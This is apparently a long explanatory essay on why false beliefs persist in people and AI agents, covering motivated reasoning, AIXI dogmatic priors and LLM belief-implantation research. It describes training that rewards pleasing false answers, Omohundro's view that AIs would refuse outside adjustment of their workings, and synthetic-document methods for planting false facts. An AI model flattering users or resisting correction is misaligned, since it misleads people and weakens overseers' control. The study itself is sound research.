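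Caplan's economics students often got angry when he told them that pushing up wages causes unemployment. Yet when these students applied for jobs, they didn't ask for a million dollars a year, because they knew that asking for too much would put employers off.

His most striking example is Stalin. Marxist philosophers objected to both modern genetics and modern physics. Stalin supported Trofim Lysenko, a quack who rejected genetics. Thousands of geneticists and plant biologists lost their posts, and Soviet agriculture suffered. But Stalin also wanted an atomic bomb. Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the project, asked its chief scientist, Igor Kurchatov, whether relativity and quantum mechanics really conflicted with Marxism. Kurchatov answered that rejecting those theories would mean rejecting the bomb too. The authorities abruptly cancelled a conference that was meant to start a purge of physicists.

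Caplan admits that a series of such examples can't prove him right, and Stalin may have been more cynical about Marxism than Caplan supposes. The story also shows that standby rationality needs a warning. Kurchatov told Beria what harm the ideology would do, but nobody would have given such a warning about a false belief whose harm had gone unnoticed, such as the villagers' belief that their river never floods.

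An offer to bet can give the same kind of warning. Someone who insists that poverty in the Third World is sure to get worse may hesitate when a listener asks for ten-to-one odds. Overcoming Bias' *Is Your Rationality on Standby?* discusses whether people could warn themselves by imagining that a belief would seriously harm them and checking whether they want to reconsider it. The post recommends betting markets instead, because imagination may be too unreliable.

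Laboratory evidence on incentives is less favourable to Caplan. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments and found that paying people for good performance most often made no difference to the average result. No replicated study had eliminated irrational choices just by raising the payment. Caplan replies that the experiments usually lasted a few hours, whereas people take years to learn a trade. Most of the experiments also avoided religion and politics, where people have a reason to want the wrong answer.

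### Do people know that their mistakes are cheap?

The theory seems to require voters to know that their votes hardly matter. Critics point out that many people say every vote counts and avoid minor parties for fear of wasting theirs. Caplan answers that people act as if they knew how little their votes matter. Turnout fell considerably when American states made people pay a tax to vote, and he thinks a fee of a couple of hundred dollars might keep most voters at home today.

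This is weaker evidence than it looks. A voter who won't pay $200 to vote on a question worth $1,000 to them need only think their chance of deciding it is below one in five. They could overestimate that chance a millionfold and still refuse to pay.

Stephen Bennett and Jeffrey Friedman also objected that people can't judge what information is worth until they have it. In extracts from his replies on EconLog (2009), Caplan points out that almost everyone deletes spam without reading it. The traveller at the bridge could likewise estimate what an inspection is worth before knowing its result.

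Friedman's deeper objection, in Cato Unbound's *Truth Isn’t Self-Evident; Mistake Isn’t Deliberate*, is that nobody can believe what they know to be false, so people with false beliefs must have tried to find the truth and failed. He adds that the stakes of a religious error are high for a believer who thinks the penalty is eternal damnation. He thinks voters are wrong about economics because it is difficult and they don't know much about it.

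Caplan replied on Cato Unbound by asking Friedman how he would classify someone who hastily accepts conclusions they like and resists those they dislike. Such a person checks some claims less carefully than others, but never believes anything they know to be false.

Paulson (2023), in *The very idea of rational irrationality*, argues that believing what is pleasant isn't rational even when error has no consequences for the believer. Believing that a policy is best means committing oneself to it. A voter who clearly saw that the policy was harmful could not keep believing it was best because the belief was pleasant. Similarly, no one could sincerely intend to jump from a third-floor window because a scientist had offered $100 for the intention alone. Paulson concludes that Caplan's explanation fails once the voter understands it.

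That is a good objection to the word "rational". It does less damage to the claim that false beliefs last longer when they do little harm to the people who hold them. That claim doesn't require voters to approve of their own habits, or even a standby mechanism. If mistakes about trade policy never hurt the people who make them, experience won't correct those mistakes, whether they began in comfort or in ignorance. Wittman (2005), one of Caplan's leading critics, agrees in *Reply to Caplan* that people are more likely to be irrational or uninformed when the consequences for them are small, and adds that it is often hard to tell which they are.

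### Staying loyal to one's group

People also prefer beliefs for reasons other than comfort. *Motivated reasoning* is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, studied a kind he calls *identity-protective cognition*, in which people reason this way to stay in agreement with their group.

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a hypothetical worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who tells colleagues that climate change worries them. The worker might lose friends, as might an English professor in Boston who called climate change a hoax. Neither can affect the climate alone, so each does best to believe what their colleagues believe. Colleagues like these push people towards the local opinion whether or not it is true.

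Kahan and his colleagues tested this against the simpler idea that people disagree about climate change because they don't understand the science. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, tested their scientific knowledge and *numeracy* (skill with numbers), and asked about their values. People who favoured both social rank and individual freedom from interference gave an average rating of 3.15, compared with 7.4 among people who favoured equality and collective responsibility.

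The survey shows clearly that scientific knowledge didn't close the gap between the two groups. Among those who favoured equality, people with higher scores in science and numeracy were slightly more worried (a correlation of 0.08), while among those who favoured rank, they were slightly less worried (−0.12). Both correlations are tiny, accounting for no more than about 1.5 per cent of the variation in a group's answers, and they are weak evidence that knowledge widened the gap. For instance, people who follow politics closely might also learn more science without using it to defend their side.

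### Reading the same numbers two ways

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) ran a better test, an experiment reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study, which in one version tested a skin cream. The table below uses made-up numbers to show the difficulty.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 80 |
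| Did not use it | 100 | 20 |

Of the people who used the cream, 71 per cent improved, compared with 83 per cent of those who didn't. A hasty reader concludes that the cream works because 200 users improved, which is more than the 80 users who got worse or the 100 non-users who improved. Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both comparisons gave the wrong answer. They swapped the column headings for some people, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion. Other people saw the same numbers as counts of cities where crime fell or rose, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

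Overall, 59 per cent of people gave the wrong answer. On the skin cream problem, 75 per cent of the most numerate tenth were right, and politics made no real difference. On the gun ban problem, only 57 per cent of them were right. Liberals did better when the numbers showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives did better when the numbers showed that it increased crime. Among less numerate people, those who would welcome the right answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those who wouldn't. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points.

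Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people stopped at the shortcut when it gave an answer they liked and did the full calculation when it didn't. If so, greater ability makes people better at defending their group's beliefs, which would be a reason to doubt that cleverer minds, human or artificial, will have fewer blind spots. But the estimated difference between the two gaps was 20 points, give or take 16, so the finding needed replication.

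Most attempts to replicate Kahan's result have failed. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues ran a similar experiment about immigration with 746 Western Europeans. Politics biased people's answers, but numerate people were no more polarized than others. Persson, Andersson and colleagues also failed to reproduce the result in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), a large study with a plan fixed in advance. Ballarini and Sloman had reported an earlier failure, but a 2017 guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, questions whether their experiment was a convincing replication.

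Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested a large, nationally representative sample of Americans on five political issues. People read the tables more accurately when the result suited their politics. But more numerate people read them more accurately than others did, whether or not the result suited their politics. The bias therefore seems real, but there is little reason to think numeracy makes it worse.

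### Different starting points

People can also read the same evidence differently without wanting to protect a belief. Crooked Timber's *Skepticism and human reason* (2023) mentions research suggesting that political polarization could come from rational responses to ambiguous evidence.

Suppose that a quick look gives the right reading of such a table 60 per cent of the time. Ann thinks it 80 per cent likely that a study of a gun ban will show that crime fell, and Ben thinks it 20 per cent likely. Both look quickly at the same table, and it seems to show that crime rose. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the table really shows this is

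(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.27

for Ann, and

(0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.86

for Ben. Ann has good reason to check the arithmetic, and Ben has much less. If Ann is good with numbers, she will find any mistake. This would produce the pattern that Kahan and colleagues reported, though neither Ann nor Ben cares what their friends think.

One of Kahan's own results suggests that expectations mattered. A person of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed crime rising than when it showed crime falling. Kahan and colleagues hadn't predicted this difference and suggest that many people on both sides expected a ban to fail.

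Expectations probably don't explain everything. Stagnaro and colleagues still found a political bias after accounting for what people already believed. Loyalty might also have shaped Ann's and Ben's expectations years before they saw the table.

### Raising the price of a wrong answer

If people hold false political beliefs because being wrong does them little harm, they should hold fewer when mistakes lose them money. Two studies from 2015 tested this by paying Americans for correct answers to factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually disagree.

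Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* that small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the answers of the two parties' supporters by about 60 per cent in one experiment. When they also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80 per cent, apparently because many people knew that they didn't know the answer. Prior, Sood and Khanna found in *You Cannot Be Serious* that both payments and a simple appeal to answer accurately reduced the differences between the parties' supporters on questions about the state of the economy.

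This could be because people think more rationally when mistakes have consequences for them. But they may also have known the better answer all along and given the worse one to support their party, as some Trump voters probably did when they picked the photograph of the smaller crowd. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky proposed a similar theory of voting, in which people vote the way football fans cheer, to show loyalty rather than to help their side win. Caplan thinks such voters are less common than those who believe what they say, because few supporters of tariffs privately think tariffs make the country poorer.

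The payments can't settle this dispute, since either kind of person would answer more accurately for money. The success of the simple appeal suggests that some people hadn't taken the questions as requests for facts. Either way, a large share of the apparent false beliefs disappeared when people were offered very small payments. The remaining disagreement is better evidence of what people really believed.

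Evidence that people don't have to look for can also change their minds. Caplan argues in Cato Unbound's *Reply to My Critics* (2006) that people who were merely ignorant would be grateful for information that contradicted their beliefs, whereas irrational people get angry. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in effect tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect persisted two months later.

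Being wrong had no worse consequences for these people after the conversation than before it, so the consequences Caplan emphasises can't explain the change. Friedman's view fits better, because they seem not to have known good rebuttals to their own evidence. But many still believed the theory after the 20 per cent fall in belief. They may also have found it easier to concede to a machine, which couldn't shun them or tell their friends. A later experiment by Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) counts against this explanation, because the conversations reduced belief about as much when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

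### Language models with political characters

In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models similar tests. They told each model to take on one of eight *personas*, characters defined by a political or social trait, and asked it to judge whether headlines were true and to interpret numerical evidence about gun control.

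Models with personas were up to 9 per cent worse than models without them at telling true headlines from false ones. Models with political personas were up to 90 per cent more likely to interpret evidence about guns correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. For example, a model that correctly interpreted 40 per cent of the results that didn't suit its persona's politics would correctly interpret 76 per cent of those that did. Instructions designed to remove the bias mostly failed.

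The bias seems to depend on the persona. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning with ten models that had no persona, and the models did not show the pattern found in humans.

Personas can also impair reasoning where no loyalty is involved. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that a model playing a physically disabled person scored 33 per cent lower on average on reasoning tests than one playing an able-bodied person. Doing badly on these tests protects no belief that disabled people share as a group, so the model was presumably acting out a stereotype. Dash's models may likewise have been acting out a stereotype of how partisans answer. The wishful thinking that Yongsatianchot and Marsella's instructions produced in simulated sports fans also looked more like imitation than self-deception.

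### What could stand in for comfort or loyalty

Training can reward a language model for agreeing with people, much as friends do, even though the model has no colleagues to be loyal to and no one has shown that it finds beliefs comforting. Suppose raters add 0.2 points to an answer that matches their politics and subtract 1 point when they notice a factual error. If they notice 5 per cent of errors about tariffs, a false answer that pleases them gains 0.2 points and loses an average of 0.05, so training would favour it. In programming, where automatic tests might catch 95 per cent of errors, a false answer would lose an average of 0.95 points, far more than the 0.2-point bonus for agreement.

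A model trained in this way would resemble Caplan's sensible shopper who becomes a careless voter. Training would have taught it different habits for different subjects, so it would need no standby mechanism. One voter's mistake hardly ever changes an election, but a model could change one by giving ten million voters the same false answer about tariffs. The harm would fall on the country, and it would correct the model only if developers measured it and used it in training.

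As with overconfidence, the model might learn only to say what pleases people while keeping an accurate belief. To help tell whether this has happened, researchers could extend Dash's experiment by asking a model with a political persona to read the gun table, then to use the same table to choose a policy for a simulated city, scored only on the crime rate. A model that was only playing a part might misreport the table but still choose the right policy, while a model whose beliefs had been changed by the persona would choose the wrong policy too.

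## Whether a capable agent would repair its own blind spots

A model that learned something false about tariffs because it pleased raters may never face consequences for the mistake. But a capable agent could look for errors in its own thinking and correct them without waiting for them to cause problems.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) expects almost every sufficiently powerful AI to repair its own blind spots. One of his examples is a chess robot, which has a strong reason to improve itself because a better way of learning would help it in every later game. It would have reason to understand its own workings in detail first, because a careless change could do lasting damage.

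Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, and a rival could profit from the habit. According to Omohundro, markets and natural selection tend to remove such flaws, but only the ones that competitors are already exploiting. He thinks a self-improving AI would instead consider every possible flaw and remove it if doing so didn't take too many resources. If so, it could correct even beliefs that reality never tests.

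The argument has four steps:

1. Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal.
2. A capable agent knows this.
3. It can inspect and improve its own thinking.
4. It will therefore find and correct its false beliefs.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) supports the first step by arguing that better reasoning makes an agent more likely to achieve its goals, so agents with very different goals should want it, along with many kinds of information. The second step is easy to grant, and the third is plausible for an AI that can search its own records, run experiments and help train its successor.

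The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a reason to want accurate beliefs in general isn't a reason to check any particular belief. *AI prediction case study 5* makes a similar objection to Omohundro. Even if irrational agents can be exploited, it doesn't directly follow that they will be driven to become rational, and some people have no wish to improve themselves.

### Mistakes not worth finding

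Bostrom accepts that some errors aren't worth correcting. Suppose an agent thinks that rain tomorrow is 60 per cent likely and a dry day 50 per cent likely. It would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains and 50 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't, so it would spend $1.10 to receive $1 whatever the weather. A bookmaker could take 10 cents from it every day, but an agent that never bets loses little by leaving the inconsistency alone.

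An agent with reliable advisers may not need much knowledge of its own. Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

Checking an idle belief takes effort and can't improve any decision. Most beliefs have at least a small chance of mattering one day, but that chance may be too small to justify a check. Suppose an agent has a million minor beliefs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of mattering too suddenly to check at the time. Suppose also that having checked a belief in advance would bring a benefit of 5 if it mattered, and that each check takes effort worth 0.001 on the same scale. Checking every belief would then take effort worth 1,000 for an expected benefit of 5. The agent does better to check none of them, even though it expects about one to matter.

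An agent that could check beliefs faster or with fewer resources would check more of them. If each check reduced its payoff by only 0.000001, the same agent would check all million beliefs. But an agent has to use its existing beliefs to judge whether a check is worthwhile, and those may be wrong too.

### Why an agent trusts its own probabilities

In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, the philosopher David Lewis compares this problem to choosing a consumer magazine. If the magazines ranked one another, you would need to know which ranking to trust before you could use one to choose a magazine. Likewise, an agent can estimate which way of forming beliefs is most accurate only by using some way of forming beliefs. Lewis calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any rival.

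A simple calculation shows why an agent with consistent probabilities tends to be immodest. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a common measure of accuracy, the quadratic score. Written as a penalty, it is (1 − *x*)² for giving probability *x* to something true and *x*² for giving it to something false. An agent whose own probability is *p* therefore expects *x* to incur an average penalty of

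*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)².

This expected penalty is lowest when *x* equals *p*. Suppose one agent is 80 per cent sure that a bridge is sound, and another is 30 per cent sure. The first expects a penalty of 0.16 for its own opinion and 0.41 for the other's. The second expects 0.21 for its own and 0.46 for the first's. Each expects to become less accurate by adopting the other's opinion, so neither can learn from this comparison that it is wrong.

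The result depends on how accuracy is measured. As with the rewards for predicting text, a score equal to the probability given to the truth would favour claiming certainty the agent lacks. The philosopher James Joyce argues that no legitimate measure of accuracy can do this. He reasons that for any consistent set of probabilities, some evidence would make it the only rational set to hold. If a measure made another set look just as good, the agent could switch to that set without learning anything. Alan Hájek has criticised this argument, and Richard Pettigrew has defended it.

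An agent also has a more practical reason for immodesty. If it is 80 per cent sure of the bridge, it expects the best results from decisions based on a probability of 80 per cent.

Lewis doesn't think immodesty is a fault. If a method implies that a rival is better, anyone who trusts it ought to switch to the rival, so people can reasonably go on trusting a method only if it is immodest. But bad methods can be immodest too. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who sees the answer "Yes" in her crystal ball when she uses it to check whether crystal-gazing is reliable.

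Lewis's more serious examples are methods that combine real observations with imaginary ones, divided equally among the possibilities. Suppose an agent has seen 1,000 white swans and no black ones. If it adds one imaginary swan of each colour, it will be 99.9 per cent sure that the next swan is white. If it adds half a million of each, it will be only 50.05 per cent sure. Lewis first proved that, for any given evidence of this kind, only one of these methods was immodest. But *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (Lewis 1974) reports a proof by Stephen Spielman that they are all immodest if estimates of accuracy ignore circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. Under that condition, even the agent that adds a million imaginary swans, and so learns almost nothing from the real ones, rates its own method as the most accurate.

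An immodest agent can still expect new evidence to improve its beliefs, as Good's theorem suggests. Suppose the agent that is 80 per cent sure of the bridge can consult an inspector who is right nine times out of ten. It doesn't know what the inspector will say, but it expects its penalty to fall from 0.16 to about 0.07.

The most an agent can expect to gain in accuracy by checking a belief is *p*(1 − *p*), the penalty it expects now, where *p* is its confidence in the belief. That is 0.25 at 50 per cent confidence, less than 0.001 at 99.9 per cent, and zero at certainty. The agent therefore sees the least reason to check the beliefs it is surest of, even though the penalty would be largest if one of them were false.

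### A prior that prevents its own correction

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how an agent with no limit on its reasoning can keep a false belief forever. The agent is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI starts by giving some probability to every environment that a computer program could produce. It revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. Nobody could run AIXI on a real computer, but researchers have used it as a model of perfect intelligence.

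Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior*. They can start from any rule of behaviour that a program could follow, such as staying in one room. They then imagine an environment that is normal as long as AIXI stays in the room but never rewards it again once it leaves, an outcome they call "hell".

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and AIXI's prior gives a probability of 10/11 to the environment with hell and 1/11 to the normal possibilities. AIXI's expected average reward is 0.2 if it stays. If it leaves, it gets 0 in the environment with hell and at most 1 otherwise. Its expected average reward for leaving is therefore at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so it stays.

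Even if hell doesn't exist and the reward outside is 1, AIXI can't learn this while it stays in the room, because environments with and without hell produce the same observations there. The probability it assigns to hell therefore stays at 10/11. It would consider leaving only if it came to expect a reward below about 0.09 for staying, because it would then have little to lose. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to other sets of possible environments by adding a version of each one that contains hell.

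The young people who believed that lightning strikes criminals could discover their mistake if they were patient, because they expected a single punishment and could enjoy the benefits of crime for years. Patience doesn't help AIXI, because it expects the punishment to last forever.

A bad prior does much less harm to an agent that only predicts. Leike and Hutter point out that when a program predicts a sequence of digits that follows some computable rule, a bad prior adds only a limited number of errors. Each new digit tests the program's prediction, whereas AIXI's actions determine which of its beliefs are tested.

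Designers are unlikely to choose a dogmatic prior, and Leike and Hutter attribute such cases to bad luck or an adversary. But a weaker version might arise in training. If a simulator ended the session with no reward whenever a robot left a marked area, the robot might learn that leaving was disastrous and keep avoiding it in a building where leaving was safe.

### What thorough exploration would risk

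One remedy is to make the agent explore more, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that exploring enough to rule out every such mistake would eventually ruin an agent in a dangerous world.

An agent can also stop exploring without any fear of hell, as the player of the two slot machines did after an unlucky start. In an example from the same paper, an agent may give up on an option before it starts producing rewards. One action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on. The agent believes there is a 50 per cent chance that this moment will never come and a 25 per cent chance that it has already come. It values each reward at 90 per cent of the same reward one step earlier.

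At the start, the uncertain action is worth a try. Trying it once and then using whichever action seems better has an average value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But suppose the agent tries the action at step 100 and earns nothing. By Bayes' rule, the agent is now 99 per cent sure that the action will never work. Another try would be worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If the action begins to work at step 200, the agent won't find out.

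Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem for agents that avoid this failure. Such an agent is guaranteed, in any environment a computer program could produce, to eventually do as well as anyone could from the position it has reached by then. They call this *asymptotic optimality*.

To meet that guarantee, the agent can't give up on any course of action for good. Suppose it jumped off a roof a hundred times, got poor results each time, and decided never to do it again. Some program could produce a world exactly like this one, except that the hundred-and-first jump brings the highest possible reward forever. The agent would miss that reward, which would break the guarantee, so it must keep trying the jump as long as it can.

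If each jump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 jumps and a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent will eventually either be destroyed or become unable to cause its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacity, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to lose that ability.

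The proof assumes that the real world offers no way to secure almost perfect rewards forever. But the conclusion applies to the three best-known agents of this kind even without that assumption. Much research on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake.

The guarantee is much stronger than a practical agent needs. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and didn't try, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out. An agent that dismisses worlds in which the next jump leads to bliss can stay off the roof, although it will never learn the truth if it lives in such a world.

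Cohen and colleagues therefore think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too great. The agent that stays in its room is prudent if hell is real and deluded if it is not, but it has the same evidence in both cases.

### When it pays not to know

Sometimes an agent could learn the truth safely and without effort, but would be worse off if it did. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes how this can happen when two people negotiate.

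Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. They bargain by letter, and either can sign a final offer that they can't withdraw. If both sign conflicting offers, there is no sale. Now suppose the seller knows that the buyer can't receive letters. A final demand for $19,000 wouldn't reach the buyer, so it couldn't stop them from signing an offer of $16,000. The seller has to give way or risk losing the sale. The buyer gains from being out of reach, but only because the seller knows about it.

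The buyer can also win this negotiation without being ignorant. In another of Schelling's examples, the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. At $17,000, the buyer would gain $3,000 from the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so they would refuse. Bostrom suggests that an AI could make similarly binding promises if it could change its own goals and let others see the change. Such an agent would have less need for ignorance. But he also notes that the usual proof that information can't hurt an agent assumes that others can't see into its mind.

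People may also avoid information to control themselves. Suppose someone will be offered a cigarette at a party tomorrow. Smoking it would bring 10 units of pleasure and, with equal probability, either 12 or 40 units of later harm. Today they weigh pleasure and harm equally, so they want to refuse either way. But they know that at the party they will count later harm at half its value.

If they don't know how great the harm would be, they will compare 10 with 13, half the average harm of 26, and refuse. Suppose a free test, available only today, could tell them the harm. If it was 40, they would still refuse. If it was 12, they would compare 10 with 6 at the party and smoke, which leaves them worse off by 2 as they judge it today. The test is therefore worth −1 to them on average, so they are better off skipping it.

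Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, prove that such a person may stop learning even when information is free. They treat the person at each moment as a separate decision-maker, and find that all of these selves are better off when the person stops than they would be if the person learned everything.

People can also use ignorance as an excuse to give in to temptation, whereas Carrillo and Mariotti's smoker uses it to resist. In an experiment described in *Strategic self-ignorance*, 58 per cent of people ignored free information about the calories in a meal, and those at risk ate significantly more as a result.

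An AI that weighs future rewards consistently would have no such conflict with its later self, but it would still have to bargain with others.

### Ways to find hidden errors

An immodest agent could discover that it is overconfident by adopting curiosity as a general policy, instead of working out whether each investigation is worthwhile. For example, it might spend 1 per cent of its time testing beliefs chosen at random, including some it was almost certain of. Suppose it tested 1,000 beliefs held with 99.9 per cent confidence, and 20 turned out to be false instead of the expected one. It would then have good reason to lower its confidence in similar beliefs to about 98 per cent, and more reason to check them.

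Leike and Hutter mention several ways to make AIXI explore more, such as rewarding it for gaining knowledge or making it optimistic about untried actions. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount and lowers that threshold over time. But their theorem implies that BayesExp will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated, so exploration needs limits. An agent could practise in a simulation, or try only actions that it can probably reverse.

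A capable agent could also learn from others. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it expects to learn enough, it may let a mentor choose the next action and watch what happens. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. The mentor needn't be an expert but must act safely, so someone teaching Mentee to fly should be a pilot.

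Mentee is guaranteed only to match its mentor. If the mentor avoids some harmless action out of superstition, Mentee may never learn that the action is safe.

Other people's experience may also fail to persuade an agent with a dogmatic prior. Suppose AIXI watches through a window as a hundred other agents leave their rooms and prosper. AIXI believes from the start that *it* will go to hell if it leaves. This belief is compatible with everything it sees from its room, including the other agents prospering, so the sight doesn't weaken it. A child who sees a bridge hold other people assumes that it will hold her too, but AIXI's prior doesn't include the assumption that what happens to others would also happen to it.

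Comparing beliefs with one another can expose errors without any new evidence. If an agent gives rain a probability of 60 per cent and a dry day 50 per cent, its squared errors will total 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it doesn't. Lowering the probabilities to 55 and 45 per cent reduces those totals to 0.405 and 0.605, so the agent becomes more accurate whether or not it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general theorem that, under measures like this one, every inconsistent set of probabilities has a consistent alternative that is more accurate in every possible world.

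But the improvement can be small. If the sky is clear and the real chance of rain is 5 per cent, an agent that puts it at 55 per cent is consistent but badly wrong. Consistency helps more when an error conflicts with many well-tested beliefs, as a flat Earth conflicts with shadows, ships and flight times. It doesn't help against a dogmatic prior, which is already consistent.

The correction would then have to come from outside the agent. A second AI with different training might doubt what the first takes for granted. AIXI's designers could also reduce the reward for staying in its room until it had almost nothing to lose by leaving, and once it left, it would see that it had been wrong about hell.

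A capable agent might not welcome help correcting its false beliefs. Omohundro expects AIs to protect their goals from any change, and someone who can alter an agent's beliefs from outside may also be able to alter its goals. The agent might therefore accept advice and data but refuse to let anyone adjust its internal workings.

### Which blind spots would last

| Blind spot | Would a capable agent repair it? | Reason |
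|---|---|---|
| Conflicting beliefs that affect its work | Yes | Comparing them costs little |
| Mistaking a cue for a cause, as with the brake light | Yes, if it suspects the mistake | It can change the cue and watch the result |
| Rare events that others have recorded | Yes | It can consult the records |
| Idle beliefs that are unlikely to matter | It could, but wouldn't | Checking costs more than it is worth |
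| A harmless option that it thinks is disastrous | It could, but wouldn't | It expects the test to ruin it |
| Facts that would weaken its position in a negotiation | It could, but wouldn't | It does better without them |
| Facts that left no trace, such as the number of hairs on Caesar's head | It couldn't | No evidence exists |
| Dangers that only a fatal experiment could reveal | It couldn't | It wouldn't survive to use the result |
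| A truth to which it gives a probability of zero | It couldn't by Bayes' rule | Multiplying zero by any evidence leaves zero |

A more capable agent could correct some false beliefs that a weaker one would keep. If it reasons faster, it can be worthwhile to check more of the beliefs that have little effect on what it does. A good theory can also replace an experiment that would be fatal, as when engineers calculate the load that would bring down a bridge. The agent could avoid permanently ruling out something true by never giving any possibility a probability of exactly zero, although it would still have trouble with possibilities it had never thought of.

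An agent's ability to find the truth matters less when it has no reason to look for it. The model with a false belief about tariffs could probably check it against trade figures in a few minutes. It would have a reason to do so if its goal was to give people good advice, but if its goal was their approval, it would gain little from learning the truth, because it would keep giving them the same answer.

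## How AI models treat evidence against what they already hold

A model with a false belief about tariffs could look up the trade figures but might then explain them away. Researchers can study this more closely in AI models than in people. They can plant a false belief in a model and argue against it, or restart a model many times from the same moment, changing one piece of evidence.

### Planting a false fact

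In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in language models and measured how deeply the models held them. Some were plainly wrong, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Others were plausible technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest were false reports of recent events, set before or after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training text ends.

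The researchers compared three ways of planting a false fact in a model. The first was to put persuasive instructions at the start of a conversation, and the second was to edit particular numbers inside the model that help store a fact. The third, *synthetic document finetuning*, was to train the model further on invented articles, textbooks and other documents that take the false fact for granted. For each fact, they mixed 40,000 such documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Most tests used Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers.

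A model might repeat a claim without believing it, so Slocum and colleagues also checked whether it used the claim in other tasks. For the false fact that cakes bake best at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C), they asked the model to write software for a smart oven and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models mostly used a false fact in such tasks if they had learned it from documents or had only read it in an instruction, but inserting the fact by editing a model's weights directly worked poorly.

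### Which facts survived a challenge

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the models would give up the false facts when challenged. They told a model that someone had just trained it on something false, and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns and point out contradictions. Models that had only read the fact in an instruction often gave it up. Models trained on invented documents kept most of their false facts, and often tried to persuade the opposing model by citing details from those documents.

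The planted facts that were plainly wrong held up less well than the others. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it. The model seems to have kept both laws and used one or the other depending on how the question was worded. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point about connected facts, since the true law of gravity is tied to much of the rest of physics. Few other facts depend on another planted claim, that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to a rival tour in 2022.

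The survival of false news about events after the training cutoff is less impressive, because nothing in the model's original training contradicted it and it was often plausible to the model from the start. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and planted the claim that they hadn't happened.

It isn't obviously unreasonable for a model to keep a planted fact, since the invented documents are most of the evidence it has. Someone who had read thousands of recipes that all gave 450°F would not change their mind because a stranger argued with them for a few minutes. The model's mistake came from bad evidence, and it may resist argument no more than it would if the fact were true.

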